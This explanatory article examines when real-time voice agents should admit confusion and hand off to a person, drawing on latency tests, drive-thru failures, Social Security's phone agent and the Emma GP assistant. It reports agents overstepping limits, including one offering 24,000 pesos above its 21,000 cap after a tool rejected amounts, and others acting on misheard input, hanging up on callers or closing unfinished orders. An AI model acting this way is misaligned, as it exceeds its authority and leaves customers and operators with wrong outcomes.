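# When a real-time voice agent should admit confusion and hand off to a human

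## How a voice agent hears, answers and misunderstands

A real-time voice agent is software that holds a spoken conversation and can take actions during it, such as placing an order or changing a booking. It may answer at a drive-thru, on a customer service line or as a phone's assistant, and callers expect a reply within a second or two. Sometimes it mishears and carries on as if it had not. A person who misheard would ask the caller to repeat the order, or fetch a colleague. Whether software can do the same depends first on how it processes the caller's words, because information about how uncertain those words are can be lost at several steps between the microphone and the reply.

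### One order through a cascade

Most spoken dialogue systems in practical use are cascades, according to *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026). A cascade runs separate models in sequence: a speech recogniser turns the caller's audio into text, a text language model works out a response, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues timed each stage of two cascades in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026). The team, most of whom work for a freight company, played recordings of a single speaker to agents that negotiate freight rates. Both cascades used the same three models but connected them with different open-source frameworks, Pipecat and LiveKit.

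When a caller asks a restaurant's voice agent for fifteen chicken wings, a small program called the turn detector first has to decide whether the caller has finished. It takes in audio and outputs a yes or no, without indicating how uncertain the decision was. The simplest detectors wait for a silence of fixed length, and *Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025) reported that the most widely used voice agents still worked this way. If the detector decides too soon, the agent interrupts the caller, but waiting longer slows every reply. In the freight test, LiveKit's detector usually needed about 0.6 seconds, but in 31% of responses it judged that the speaker had more to say and waited its maximum of 2.5 seconds.

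The recogniser turns audio into text while the detector is still deciding. In the freight test, the final transcript was ready about 0.23 seconds after the speaker stopped. A cascade usually loses the most information during transcription. "Fifteen" and "fifty" sound alike, and a recogniser may rate them almost equally likely, say 48% against 52%. It then passes on only the likelier word, so the language model receives "fifty chicken wings" with no sign that "fifteen" was only four percentage points behind.

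Older systems often kept alternative guesses at what the caller had said. *Voice Agents*, a survey by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), describes word confusion networks, which carried these alternatives into the system's estimate of what the caller wanted. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, by Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), argues that current designs have largely abandoned this approach. A language model now chooses an action directly from the transcribed words, without information about how uncertain the transcription was.

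The language model takes in text and produces text. It may detect that fifty wings is an unusual order for one caller, but it cannot listen to the audio again. It can also make a tool call, which is a request to another program such as the restaurant's order system. In both freight cascades, the first words took about 0.7 seconds, and a tool call added roughly a second more. Last, the synthesiser turns the text into speech. It reads guesses and certainties in the same even tone, so the caller won't hear any doubt unless the language model has written it into the sentence.

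In one line of the freight test, for example, the speaker said in Spanish that he was thinking of eighteen thousand, "no, eighteen thousand five hundred". The recogniser dropped the "five hundred" in 20 of 26 cascade calls. In 12 of the 26, the agent's reply showed which figure it had taken, and in 11 of those it was 18,000. Popoca Moran and colleagues trace the error to the transcript, because the language model repeated the figure it was given. One line from one speaker cannot establish how often this happens, but it shows that a capable language model does not protect against a transcript that looks clean but is missing a number.

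### Speech language models and full-duplex speech

A speech language model takes in audio and produces speech without a separate transcript in between. When a caller orders fifteen wings, the model can in principle use the caller's tone and pacing, which a transcript discards, to help decide between "fifteen" and "fifty". Early products of this kind still waited for the caller's turn to end before speaking. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains that ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode relied on silence to detect the end of a turn, so a short pause or some background noise could make it start talking.

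GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. Many times a second, it chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that this removes the turn detector from the audio path. The voice model delegates harder work to a separate reasoning model while keeping the conversation going. Developers can choose the reasoning model, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*.

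Popoca Moran and colleagues put GPT-Live through the same test as the two cascades:

| | Pipecat (cascade) | LiveKit (cascade) | GPT-Live (speech language model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait for an answer | 2.6 s | 3.1 s | 2.4 s |
| Wait that 5% of answers exceeded | 4.6 s | 4.6 s | 4.8 s |
| Extra wait for a tool call | 1.0 s | 1.1 s | 0.9 s |
| Word errors per 100 words spoken | 6.0 | 4.9 | 1.5 |
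| Errors per 100 sums of money | 13.0 | 12.6 | 2.9 |

The speed advantage is small. OpenAI's published figure of 0.8 seconds for GPT-Live matches the model's own timestamps, but both leave out about 1.4 seconds that the audio spends in the network and OpenAI's service. Xu and colleagues likewise give only a theoretical delay, 0.16 seconds, for Moshi, an earlier full-duplex model. The difference in hearing is much larger. GPT-Live's transcript kept the "five hundred" in all 13 of its calls. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), a different cascade also did badly on self-corrections, scoring 0.176 against 0.588 for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime.

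Doubt can still disappear inside a speech language model, and it is harder to see where. Xu and colleagues point out that a cascade exposes its intermediate outputs, so an engineer can find the faulty step. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that some speech language models behave like cascades because they retain information about how a person spoke but fail to use it. It also reports that real cascades did better in background noise. Ultravox was nearly indistinguishable from a cascade with the same language model, but Qwen2-Audio was not. Delegation can also restore the gap that the design had closed, as it did in the freight test when GPT-Live handed its tool calls to a text model that read a transcript.

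Speaking while a tool runs is also risky. In 65% of the GPT-Live responses that depended on a price or compensation check, the agent started talking before the result arrived. In one call, it offered 24,000 pesos, above its limit of 21,000, after the tool had rejected the amounts the agent tried.

### Why speech is harder than typed chat

Unlike a typed message, speech can reach the agent incomplete or obscured by noise around the caller. Ivry, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress*, give the example of a parcel for fifteen Oak Street that goes to number fifty because noise covered the end of the word. They also cite tests in which clipped recordings led recognisers to output words that nobody had said. Phone lines compress the sound, and callers have to spell out email addresses and order codes aloud. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, found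 that accents reduced performance more than noise or interruptions did, although the effect was large for one company's model and very small for another's. Mishearing can therefore affect one group of callers much more than others.

A voice agent also has to determine who is talking, and to whom. Everything a user types into a chat window is meant for the chatbot, but Latif and colleagues observe that most sound reaching a microphone is not meant for the agent. The agent can take a bystander's "fifty" as the caller's answer instead of the caller's own "fifteen", even when the recogniser gets both words right. Rudaz and colleagues filmed people using ChatGPT's voice mode while they played cards or read the newspaper at home. The participants adjusted how they talked because anything they said might trigger a response from the agent.

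Callers also correct themselves aloud. Someone typing can delete "fifty" before pressing send, but a caller says "fifty, sorry, fifteen", and the agent may have placed the order by the time the caller says "fifteen". Xu and colleagues use the term commitment boundary for the point at which a revisable interpretation becomes a stored fact, a plan or a request ready to execute. Commitment need not happen when the sound ends, so an agent can prepare a reply early and still hold back the order. A caller also has no screen showing the order, so they can't check the number unless the agent reads it back.

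Silence is the last difference, and it limits what an agent can do about the others. In human conversation, the most common gap between speakers is under 0.2 seconds. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (2015) links gaps of 0.7 seconds or more to unwelcome answers, and describes a telephone caller who asked a question, heard nothing for two seconds and answered "probably not" himself. *Video Consultations Between Patients and Clinicians* (2020) found that people in medical video calls tolerated delays of about 0.2 seconds, but that delays of about half a second or more led to silences and people talking over each other.

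Callers allow software more time than that. Popoca Moran and colleagues set the limit at four seconds, based on earlier work on virtual agents in which longer delays spoiled the experience. All three of their systems had median response times under four seconds, but each exceeded the limit in its slowest 5% of answers. If an agent rechecks a doubtful order, it must finish in what remains of the four seconds or say something to cover the wait. A short filler such as "one second" makes a delay feel shorter.

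### Two ways to fail, and how sure to be

In a non-understanding, the agent fails to interpret what the caller said and detects the failure. For example, noise from a passing lorry causes the recogniser to return an empty transcript, so the agent has an obvious reason to ask again. In a misunderstanding, the agent reaches a wrong interpretation and treats it as right.

In one call of the freight test, the agent mistook a listener's "ok" for agreement to a price. The speaker had asked for 18,000 pesos. While the agent was saying that it could raise its offer to sixteen thousand and something, the test program played an "ok" of the kind people use to show they are listening. The agent stopped, registered an agreement at 16,500 and hung up. Each system handled 15 such calls, and a stray "ok" led the agent to register an agreement in three of Pipecat's, two of LiveKit's and none of GPT-Live's.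 These counts are small, and the team did not test them statistically.

The record of that call shows why misunderstandings are harder to catch than non-understandings. The log contained the agent's whole message, including a closing question about whether the two sides agreed, but the agent had spoken only the beginning. Because the "ok" follows that question in the log, it looks like a plain yes to the language model and to anyone who reads the log later. A non-understanding is visible at once, for example as an empty transcript or an item that is not on the menu. After a misunderstanding, the transcript looks normal, the tool call is valid and the reply is fluent, so the first sign of trouble may be the customer's complaint.

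A reliable estimate of how likely the interpretation is to be right would help. Calibration is the agreement between an agent's confidence, stated or internal, and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated agent is 90% confident in each of 100 orders, about 90 will be right, though 87 or 93 could easily happen by chance. If only 70 are right, the agent is overconfident by 20 points. If 99 are right, it is underconfident and will ask callers needless questions.

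False confidence means acting or speaking with more certainty than the agent's accuracy warrants. An agent shows it by getting 70 of 100 orders right but treating every order as 90% likely to be right. An agent also shows it when its internal score is a well-calibrated 60%, but it says "Fifty wings, got it" and sends the order to the kitchen.

Calibration alone is not enough to catch errors. If an agent assigns 90% confidence to every order and 90 out of 100 are right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which ten are wrong. A high score for recognising a word also doesn't mean the agent understood the speaker. The recogniser got the "ok" right and could have justifiably given it a high score, but the agent still misread what the speaker meant by it.

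### How people repair misunderstandings

People constantly mishear each other and have settled ways of dealing with it. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) defines grounding as the process by which two speakers establish that they have understood each other well enough for their current purpose. A listener may have failed to notice that anyone spoke, noticed without hearing the words, heard the words without grasping the meaning, or understood. Speakers look for positive evidence of understanding rather than assuming it when nobody objects. A nod or an "uh huh" is enough for gossip, but people want more for a number or an address. In British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated the telephone number back over 70% of the time. People want stronger evidence when more depends on being understood, which gives a designer reason to hold a delivery address to a higher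 standard than a choice of sauce.

Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks found in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977) that speakers mostly fix problems in their own speech, usually within the same turn or just after it. Listeners give them a chance to do this by holding back, often until slightly after the turn ends. An agent that answers at the first silence takes that chance away. When listeners do step in, their requests for clarification range from weak to strong, depending on how precisely they locate the problem: "Huh?", then "Who?", then a partial repetition, then "You mean...?" with a guess at the meaning.

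Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, tested this ordering on 48.5 hours of informal talk in 12 languages. Listeners asked for a repair about once every 1.4 minutes and tended to use the most specific form they could. Noise raised the estimated share of requests that took the less specific "Huh?" form from 39% to 78%. The speakers were families and friends, so the rate may not apply to a pizza order. Still, people who know each other well evidently ask for repairs routinely, so it isn't strange for a voice agent to ask occasionally.

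Voice agents can be designed with two counterparts to these habits, clarification and confirmation. A clarification asks the caller to repeat, choose or explain ("How many wings was that?"). A confirmation reads an interpretation back so that the caller can correct it ("Fifteen wings, one-five?"). Each adds a turn and a few seconds to the call, and can fail if the agent also mishears the reply.

### Act, ask or hand off

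If the agent is unsure about the wings order, it can act and send fifty wings to the kitchen, ask the customer to clarify or confirm, or hand off the conversation to a person. Latif and colleagues give a slightly different list for audio agents (act, wait, ask or remain silent), which does not include a handoff to a person. Acting is fastest but leaves the customer to discover any error. Asking works as long as the agent can understand the answer. A handoff takes up a worker's time and may put the customer in a queue, but it is the only one of the three that does not depend on the same software recognizing the customer's speech correctly the next time.

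## What went wrong at drive-thru speakers

The best public record of voice agents that needed a person comes from drive-thrus, because customers film the exchange and the order often appears on a screen beside the speaker. In several of the filmed failures no worker took over, even though a handoff is easier at a drive-thru than almost anywhere else. The crew is a few metres away, and a worker wearing a headset can start talking to the customer.

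The accounts are second-hand. The fullest is *8 Times AI Fast Food Drive Thru Ordering Was A Complete Disaster*, a collection of videos and customer complaints from the food website Chowhound. No chain has released the software's logs for these orders, so we have to use what the agent said or displayed next to infer how it interpreted the customer.

### Taco Bell: 18,000 cups of water and one Mountain Dew

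Taco Bell began introducing voice AI in 2023 and had it at over 500 US locations when two clips spread in 2025, according to the BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters*. In one, a driver asks for 18,000 cups of water. The agent makes a short noise and goes silent, and a few seconds later a worker asks what he would like to order. *Taco Bell is having second thoughts about relying on AI* reports that the aim was to "bypass" the AI and reach a person. Chowhound reports that other customers also use the trick of quickly shouting huge orders.

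The agent probably heard the number correctly. The quantity was the sign of a problem, and a simple cap on how many of one item the software accepts would have caught it. But the clip doesn't show why the agent went quiet. Chowhound credits the system with stopping before it processed an extreme order, whereas the BBC writes that the customer "seemingly crashed" it. Or a worker who was listening may have cut it off. The driver reaches a person in all three cases, but the agent detected a problem only if Chowhound's account is right.

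The other clip has more than 21.5 million views on Instagram. A man orders "a large Mountain Dew" and the agent replies, "and what will you drink with that?" He names the drink again, but the agent keeps asking the same question and no worker comes on the line. According to Chowhound, he punched the steering wheel, yelled and drove off.

It is harder to tell what the agent heard this time. The recogniser may have missed the name of the drink on every attempt. But the words "with that" suggest that the agent may have registered the Mountain Dew as the order, and that a later step still required a drink to go with it. Better speech recognition would not have fixed that. Either way, the evidence of trouble grew each time the agent repeated its question and got the same answer in an angrier voice. Software could have detected the problem by counting the repeats, without understanding the answer.

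A person stepped in within seconds for the joke order but never for the ordinary one. That is the wrong way round, but it is what one would expect if staff step in only when an order looks strange, since one large Mountain Dew looks fine on a screen.

### McDonald's: items that nobody ordered

McDonald's tested an IBM voice agent at over 100 restaurants. Morris (2024) reported in *McDonald's just fired its drive-thru AI and is turning to humans instead* that the company ended the partnership in June 2024 and planned to remove the systems by the end of July. Many McDonald's restaurants have two ordering lanes, each with its own speaker, that merge before the payment window.

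One customer said she heard her total just as a driver in the next lane started to order. That driver asked for a Diet Coke, and the agent added it to the customer's order. When she told the agent to remove it, the agent replaced it with nine sweet iced teas, and she drove off. Chowhound's account doesn't mention a worker. The agent may well have recognised "Diet Coke" perfectly but mistaken who said it. The voice was new and came after the order had been totalled, which were both signs of a different speaker. A stronger sign of a mistake followed when the customer's request to remove one drink left her with nine.

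In the best-known of the McDonald's videos, two young women laugh and scream at a screen that lists two orders of ten-piece McNuggets and then 19 more. They briefly turn the phone away, and when they turn it back the number has gone up again. The published description doesn't explain what the agent took as a request for more. It may have treated the noise in the car as speech, but that is a guess. The error was visible on the screen, where the quantity kept rising while the customers protested. Chowhound's account again mentions nobody stepping in. The BBC mentions a customer who ended up with hundreds of dollars' worth of nuggets by mistake.

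Another customer wanted water and plain ice cream, and the agent added butter and ketchup. She explained that she wanted only the two items. The agent added a second caramel sundae and kept four ketchup packets and three pats of butter. (Morris, describing what appears to be the same video, counts two pats, which gives an idea of how loosely these events have been recorded.)

One man asked for coffee with creamer and sugar, and the agent asked whether he had ordered a bacon, egg and cheese biscuit. It asked again after he repeated his order, and once more when he gave up and tried to cancel the coffee. The question resembled a confirmation, but the agent didn't use his corrections.

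Chowhound says customers' anger persuaded McDonald's to end the test, but McDonald's did not give that reason in its own statement. The company told Fortune that its work with IBM had made it confident that voice ordering would be part of its restaurants' future. It gave no error rate for the test.

### White Castle and KFC: a misheard total and an admitted failure

In a White Castle drive-thru video from August 2025, the screen showed a total of $147.60, and the customer asked why it was $147. The order then changed to include 100 Number Seven combos, for a new total of $15,400. Chowhound's explanation is that the software turned "one hundred forty-seven" into "one hundred number sevens". If so, the mistake was hard to catch from the words alone, because the phrases sound alike and the combo is a real menu item. The jump in price was a clearer sign, since the total rose about a hundredfold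 after the customer had only asked a question. White Castle lets customers call for an employee, but Chowhound doesn't report whether this one did.

Among the cases Chowhound collected, only the agent at KFC in Australia said that it hadn't understood. In July 2024, a news reporter ordered a meal on camera, and the agent told him a couple of times that it hadn't got what he said. After a long pause, a person took over. This was a non-understanding that ended in a handoff, which is roughly what should happen, though it was slow.

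Another reporter tried a drive-thru voice agent in early 2025, ordering combinations, asking what came with an item and cancelling something. At times the agent went silent, said it didn't understand or repeated itself. Then it told the reporter to pull forward with the order unfinished. The bag contained the cancelled item and was missing many parts of the meal. Admitting confusion didn't help the customer because the agent closed the order anyway.

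### How often workers step in

The videos can't show how common these failures are, because people share the funny ones and not routine mistakes like the wrong sauce on a burger. Taco Bell says its agents had successfully processed two million orders by the time the clips spread, but that is the company's own count and includes only successes.

The best independent figures come from Intouch Insight, a company that sells mystery shopping, in which paid shoppers visit as ordinary customers and then fill in a questionnaire. It has run three rounds of visits to drive-thrus with voice AI, with 40 visits to each of three chains per round. In the January round, reported in *Emerging Experiences* (2025), shoppers came at lunch or dinner and ordered a main item, a side and a drink, with one customization. The *Drive-Thru Study* (2025) covers a separate round that summer, and the *2026 Drive-Thru Study*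 (2026) covers the latest.

| | January 2025 | June–July 2025 | June–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains | Bojangles, Taco Bell, Wendy's | Three chains introducing voice AI | Burger King, Taco Bell, Wendy's |
| Agent took the whole order | 74% (89 of 120) | 72% | 64% (77 of 120) |
| Agent took part, worker helped or took over | 22% (26 of 120) | 21% | 13% (15 of 120) |
| Remaining visits | 4% | 7% (agent only greeted the customer) | 23% (agent took none of the order) |
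| Orders correct at voice AI locations | 83% | 83% | 91% |
| Orders correct in Intouch's main study | 89% | 87% | 89% |
| Shoppers who had to repeat themselves | 25% | 34% | Nearly 30% |

The drop from 72% to 64% in the first row of percentages comes from visits in which the agent took no part. There were 28 of these in 2026, at restaurants that were reportedly using voice AI. Intouch doesn't explain them, but staff may have switched the agent off or answered first. The agent finished 84% of the orders it began in 2026 (77 of 92), up from about 77% a year earlier. That improvement is modest, and part of it could come from differences in which chains the shoppers visited each year.

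Intouch's exact accuracy figures are 82.5% in 2025 and 90.8% in 2026. The 2026 figure matches 109 correct orders out of 120, and no whole number of correct orders out of 92 or 77 would produce it. It therefore seems to include the 28 orders in which the agent had no part, so it reflects the accuracy of restaurants that have voice AI more than that of the voice AI itself. The gain is ten more correct orders out of 120, which is also close to what chance alone could produce.

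Trade press reports a much lower figure for 2026. PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026) cites QSR Magazine's 2026 Drive-Thru Report for the claim that AI completed 40% of orders without an employee at Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's, double the previous year's rate. But the 77 completed orders at the same three chains are 64% of all visits and 84% of those in which the agent took part. The claimed doubling doesn't fit either, because it implies a 2025 rate of 20%, while Intouch published 72%.

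One possible explanation is that the magazine used a narrower definition of AI. The web page for Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study 2026* (2026) lists a comparison of "Automation vs. true AI ordering", so the full data may separate scripted systems from conversational ones, and the magazine may have counted only the latter. PYMNTS does not report how many orders the 40% is based on or define a completed order. Without these details, Intouch's published counts are safer to use.

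### What an intervention rate leaves out

Intouch also reported the January 2025 interventions by chain. The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion* attributes rates of 3% to Bojangles, 30% to Taco Bell and 33% to Wendy's. With 40 visits to each chain, those rates correspond to 1, 12 and 13 interventions. The article treats the low Bojangles rate as a sign that the chain's supplier, Hi Auto, has a mature product, but it omits the accuracy scores from the same Intouch study.

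| January 2025 | Visits with an intervention | Orders correct |
|---|---|---|
| Bojangles | 3% | 78% |
| Wendy's | 33% | 80% |
| Taco Bell | 30% | 93% |

Bojangles had the fewest interventions but also the lowest accuracy, so a low intervention rate doesn't by itself show that an agent is getting orders right. About nine of its 40 orders came out wrong and a worker stepped in on only one visit, so at least eight wrong orders went through without intervention. These numbers are small, and accuracy was judged by what was in the bag, so the kitchen may have made some of the errors. Across the three chains, though, Intouch attributed 65% of the wrong orders to the agent's inability to handle a customization.

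In the summer 2025 round, 81% of orders were correct when the agent took the whole order, compared with 95% when it started the order and then transferred the customer to an employee. The second figure rests on about 25 visits, so it means roughly one wrong order, but it makes sense that accuracy was higher. Employees stepped in mostly because the agent couldn't handle a customization, answer a question or deal with an item that had run out, which are problems that everyone at the speaker can notice. No one stepped in on the wrong orders that the agent finished alone. Shoppers served only by the agent still reported 97% satisfaction, so asking customers how they liked the service wouldn't have found the errors.

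An intervention rate also doesn't show who noticed the problem. One of Intouch's shoppers wrote that the agent started taking the order and then transferred it to staff. Another found five salads on the order and had to speak up before a human confirmed that there should be one of each item. A third kept asking for a change that the agent said was unavailable, until staff "eventually answered". Each case counts as one intervention, although the first may have been a handoff by the agent and the customer caught the mistake in the second. Of the shoppers who went from the agent to a person, 42% gave glitches as the reason, but that figure doesn't show whether the software had detected any.

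Workers often notice when the agent goes wrong. McGraw Hill's *Taco Bell Is Having Second Thoughts About AI at the Drive-Thru* (2025) describes employees monitoring nearly every order, ready to step in. Some customers who raised their voices at the agent were surprised when a worker broke in and said staff had been listening all along.

Neither intervention rate nor containment rate, the share of conversations that end without reaching a person, shows whether a voice agent recognises when it needs help. Suppose that 20 of every 100 orders at a restaurant need a person. The intervention rate is 20% if the agent recognises all 20 and hands them off, if it recognises none and workers with headsets catch every one, or if it hands off 20 easy orders and sends 20 wrong ones to the kitchen. To tell these cases apart, a restaurant would have to record who started each intervention and whether the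 order was going wrong at the time. None of the published drive-thru figures include this information.

It is also a problem if the customer can't tell that a person is involved. Presto Automation sold voice agents to restaurant chains and told investors that its product eliminated the need for human order-taking. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found this claim misleading because the vast majority of orders taken with Presto's own technology had needed human intervention. The commission also found that Presto had at first used another company's speech technology without disclosing it. Presto settled, and the commission imposed no fine.

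Presto's human helpers worked away from the restaurant, so a mystery shopper who heard the same synthetic voice throughout could record an order as completed by the AI alone even if a person had helped. Having people support an agent may be the best way to run one. But measuring how well the agent copes by itself requires knowing how much of the work those people do, which Presto's investors didn't know.

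### The chains at the end of 2026

In response to the 2025 clips, Dane Mathews, Taco Bell's chief digital and technology officer, told the Wall Street Journal that the company would coach teams on when to run voice AI and when to monitor it or step in. He thought a person might do better at busy restaurants with long lines. Under this approach, managers decide whether to use the agent based on the time of day. This can keep the agent out of hard conditions, but it doesn't help a customer at a quiet hour when the agent gets stuck on a Mountain Dew order.

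Staffing makes the advice harder to follow. Desert de Oro, a company that runs Taco Bell restaurants, describes its early trial in *Voice AI in the Drive-Thru*. Usage was around 50%, and staff sometimes stepped in to clarify orders. One manager valued the agent most when cashiers were on break and he was covering the front counter and drive-thru alone. An area coach said it helped late at night, when few people are on shift. The agent saves the most work at these times, but nobody may be free to listen in, so relying on workers to notice its mistakes is least safe then.

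The clips did not slow the rollout for long. By July 2026, Taco Bell had voice AI at over 890 restaurants in 38 states and was expanding its partnership with the supplier Omilia (Revell, *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*, 2026). In October, PYMNTS still put the number at more than 890 and said that workers there were quitting less because they no longer had to take every order over a headset (*Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less*, 2026). Wendy's, which has used its FreshAI system since 2023, also plans to keep developing its digital ordering, according to Fortune (2026).

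Bojangles and Hi Auto signed a multi-year extension in October. Their agent, Bo-Linda, now works at nearly 500 locations and handles more than a million orders a week with a 98% success rate, according to the news release behind QSR Web's *Bojangles extends AI drive-thru partnership as Bo-Linda tops 1M weekly orders* (2026). The release doesn't define "success". If it means that the agent finished the order without a worker, the rate is almost the same as the one Intouch's shoppers saw in January 2025, when 78% of the orders were correct. The agent may have become much more accurate since then, but the 98% figure doesn't show whether it has.

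Checkers and Rally's, two burger brands under one owner, report the sharpest improvement. PYMNTS wrote on 3 December that their voice AI takes 1.1 million drive-thru orders a month, can switch between English and Spanish mid-order, and needs crew intervention half as often as in January. The brands plan to use it at more than 360 drive-thrus by the end of March 2027. Without the starting rate, "half" could mean a fall from 30% to 15% or from 4% to 2%. The agent may understand more, or it may just ask for help less often, and only order accuracy over the same months would show which.

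McDonald's is also returning to voice AI, now working with Google Cloud after its earlier work with IBM, according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Finds Voice AI Still Needs a Human Touch*. Its new system, ArchIQ, will take drive-thru orders, track stock and weigh bags before handoff, with a US rollout starting in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026). Weighing a bag can reveal a missing burger, but it can't catch a misheard order, because the system compares the bag with the order the agent entered. If the agent enters nine sweet teas by mistake and the crew packs nine, the weight will match.

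## What went wrong on customer phone lines and phone assistants

A drive-thru customer who gives up on the agent can pull forward to the window, but someone phoning a benefits office or a doctor's surgery may have to queue for an hour to reach a person who could help. Three different faults can leave a caller without help, and each has a different remedy, though news reports tend to describe all such calls as the AI failing to understand.

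An undetected error is a misunderstanding or wrong answer that the agent doesn't detect, so nothing prompts it to transfer the call. Better speech recognition and calibration help with these errors. In a blocked handoff, the agent has plenty of evidence of trouble, because it keeps failing to understand or the caller has asked for a person, but its settings don't allow a transfer. Fixing this requires a rule change. In a failed handoff, the agent tries to transfer the call and nobody picks up, so someone has to staff the phones or repair the connection.

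### Social Security's 74 answers

The US Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits to more than 70 million people, put a voice agent on its national phone number in April 2025. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), a report by the agency's Office of the Inspector General, describes the software as a conversational chatbot with responses to 74 frequently asked questions.

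John McGing, a former Social Security employee, called on behalf of his son to ask how to prevent overpayments that the government might later claim back. According to KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*, the voice agent gave canned answers to more general questions no matter what he said, and pressing keys on his phone did nothing. It eventually connected him to an employee, but only by accident, when it "glitched or whatever", as he put it.

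*How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* describes about 25 test calls to Social Security's phone agent by AARP, an organisation for older Americans. In one, the tester asked how to estimate a benefit, and the agent recommended the agency's website in general terms. When the tester repeated the question word for word, the agent pointed to the website again and added a rule about how early people can apply for retirement. A client of a Philadelphia legal aid group wanted to know whether the agency had processed a request to reconsider an overpayment, but heard about a federal railroad retirement programme and domestic partnerships.

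These look like undetected errors. The agent appears to have matched a specific question to the nearest stock answer when it should have concluded that none fitted. A caller who repeats a question word for word is giving the same warning as the Taco Bell customer who kept naming his Mountain Dew.

Kristen Dama, the legal aid group's managing attorney, told AARP that the agent hung up on callers when it determined that it had answered their question. Four senators described the same problem in a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2025) and asked the agency how the software determines this. On a phone line, false confidence does the most harm when the agent hangs up, because the caller can't object.

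The senators also mentioned an audio clip of a caller who repeatedly asked for a live agent and never got one. The handoff may have been blocked, or the speech recogniser may have missed the request each time. The senators described the clip too briefly in their letter to tell which happened. The voice agent did have a way to transfer calls, since it told some callers to say "agent".

Marcela Escobar-Alava, the agency's chief information officer under President Biden, told KFF Health News that her team had worked on such a bot but wanted to clean up the policy data behind it before launch. Dama thought the agent had improved dramatically since its rollout. For *In the last year, it's gotten a lot worse*, Savin, Freitag and Borus interviewed 52 specialists who help people claim disability benefits. They recommended letting callers bypass the automated system, especially callers with communication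 disabilities.

The agency's statistics can't show how often the agent got things wrong. According to the audit, the agency served 68 million callers in the 2025 fiscal year, 65% more than the year before. The audit's other figures imply that employees handled about 33 million of those calls and automation about 35 million. The same calculation for 2024 gives roughly 38 million and 4 million, so the entire increase came from automated calls. Until April 2025, the agency also counted automated responses instead of calls, which may have inflated the totals for earlier months. In September 2025, automation handled 1.6 million calls, well below the year's monthly average of almost 2.9 million.

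The agency counts an automated call as served whether or not the answer was right. In its post-call survey, 87% of respondents said their problem had been resolved on first contact, but the agency offers the survey only to callers who spoke with an employee. Callers who dealt only with automation can leave feedback on the website, a poor way to reach people who chose to phone. McGing could have taken the survey because a glitch put him through to an employee, but a caller whom the agent had misunderstood and disconnected could not.

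### Emma and the Yorkshire accent

Emma is a voice agent that answers the phone for doctors' surgeries in England. It was taking calls for nearly one million patients, according to NDTV's *Meet EMMA*. It picks up at once, asks why the patient is calling, takes a name, date of birth and address, and sends a written request to the surgery. Staff read the request and decide what to do, so Emma doesn't diagnose anyone.

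The fullest account is *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), by the patients' watchdog Healthwatch Doncaster, which gathered experiences from patients and surgeries across South Yorkshire. The most common complaint was that Emma, the phone assistant, couldn't understand the local accent. One patient couldn't get her answers across in four separate calls. When Emma can't make out a word, it asks the caller to spell it, and may then ask for the spelling in the alpha-bravo-charlie alphabet. Spelling can prevent a misheard medicine name from leading to the wrong drug, but few people can spell their medication. Emma is most likely to ask callers with strong accents or names that are uncommon in English.

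Another patient was in serious pain and needed to be seen that day, but the surgery's app had offered her an appointment a week away, so she phoned. Emma kept repeating itself and couldn't understand her. She explained her symptoms, was told to go to the emergency department, and hung up in tears. The call counted as answered in the surgery's figures.

In both calls, the software could detect the trouble. An agent that asks a caller to repeat or spell a word has already detected a non-understanding, and it can count how many times it has asked. Suppliers told Healthwatch Doncaster that each surgery can set how many times a patient must ask before reaching a person, and which phrases trigger an immediate transfer. Many surgeries didn't know they could change these settings. A patient who says at the start that she has no smartphone or internet is transferred automatically only if the surgery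 has set that up.

The accent cases are therefore best classed as blocked handoffs, although the watchdog doesn't say what the settings were on any particular call or whether those patients asked for a person. Better speech recognition would have prevented the difficulty, but even without it, a rule that transfers callers after the second failed attempt would have limited the harm.

One surgery in Sheffield turned its system off. Another had brought in the phone assistant Emma because it couldn't recruit receptionists. Patients who couldn't use Emma started queuing outside before eight in the morning, and those still on the phone complained that the people at the door were taking all the same-day appointments. The surgery then stopped taking same-day bookings in person, which removed the one route that had worked for the patients who couldn't use Emma. It later switched Emma off too. A surgery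 in Barnsley kept its system despite early problems with accents, and its manager said she would do it again.

The watchdog found that the surgeries where things went well had someone who read Emma's output, reported errors and checked that the fixes worked. Surgeries can also keep a list of phone numbers that bypass the agent, but almost no patients knew about it, and some surgeries only took requests to join by email or online form.

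A stroke patient's experience led to another withdrawal in South Yorkshire. The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea* reports that the stroke had left her with fragmented speech and able to hold the phone with only one hand. Emma, the AI receptionist, asked her not to use speakerphone, which she needed. She tried several times to book an appointment, then moved to another surgery. Emma's request suggests that it had detected poor audio, but the speakerphone was only part of the difficulty, and the account does not show that Emma offered to transfer her to a person.

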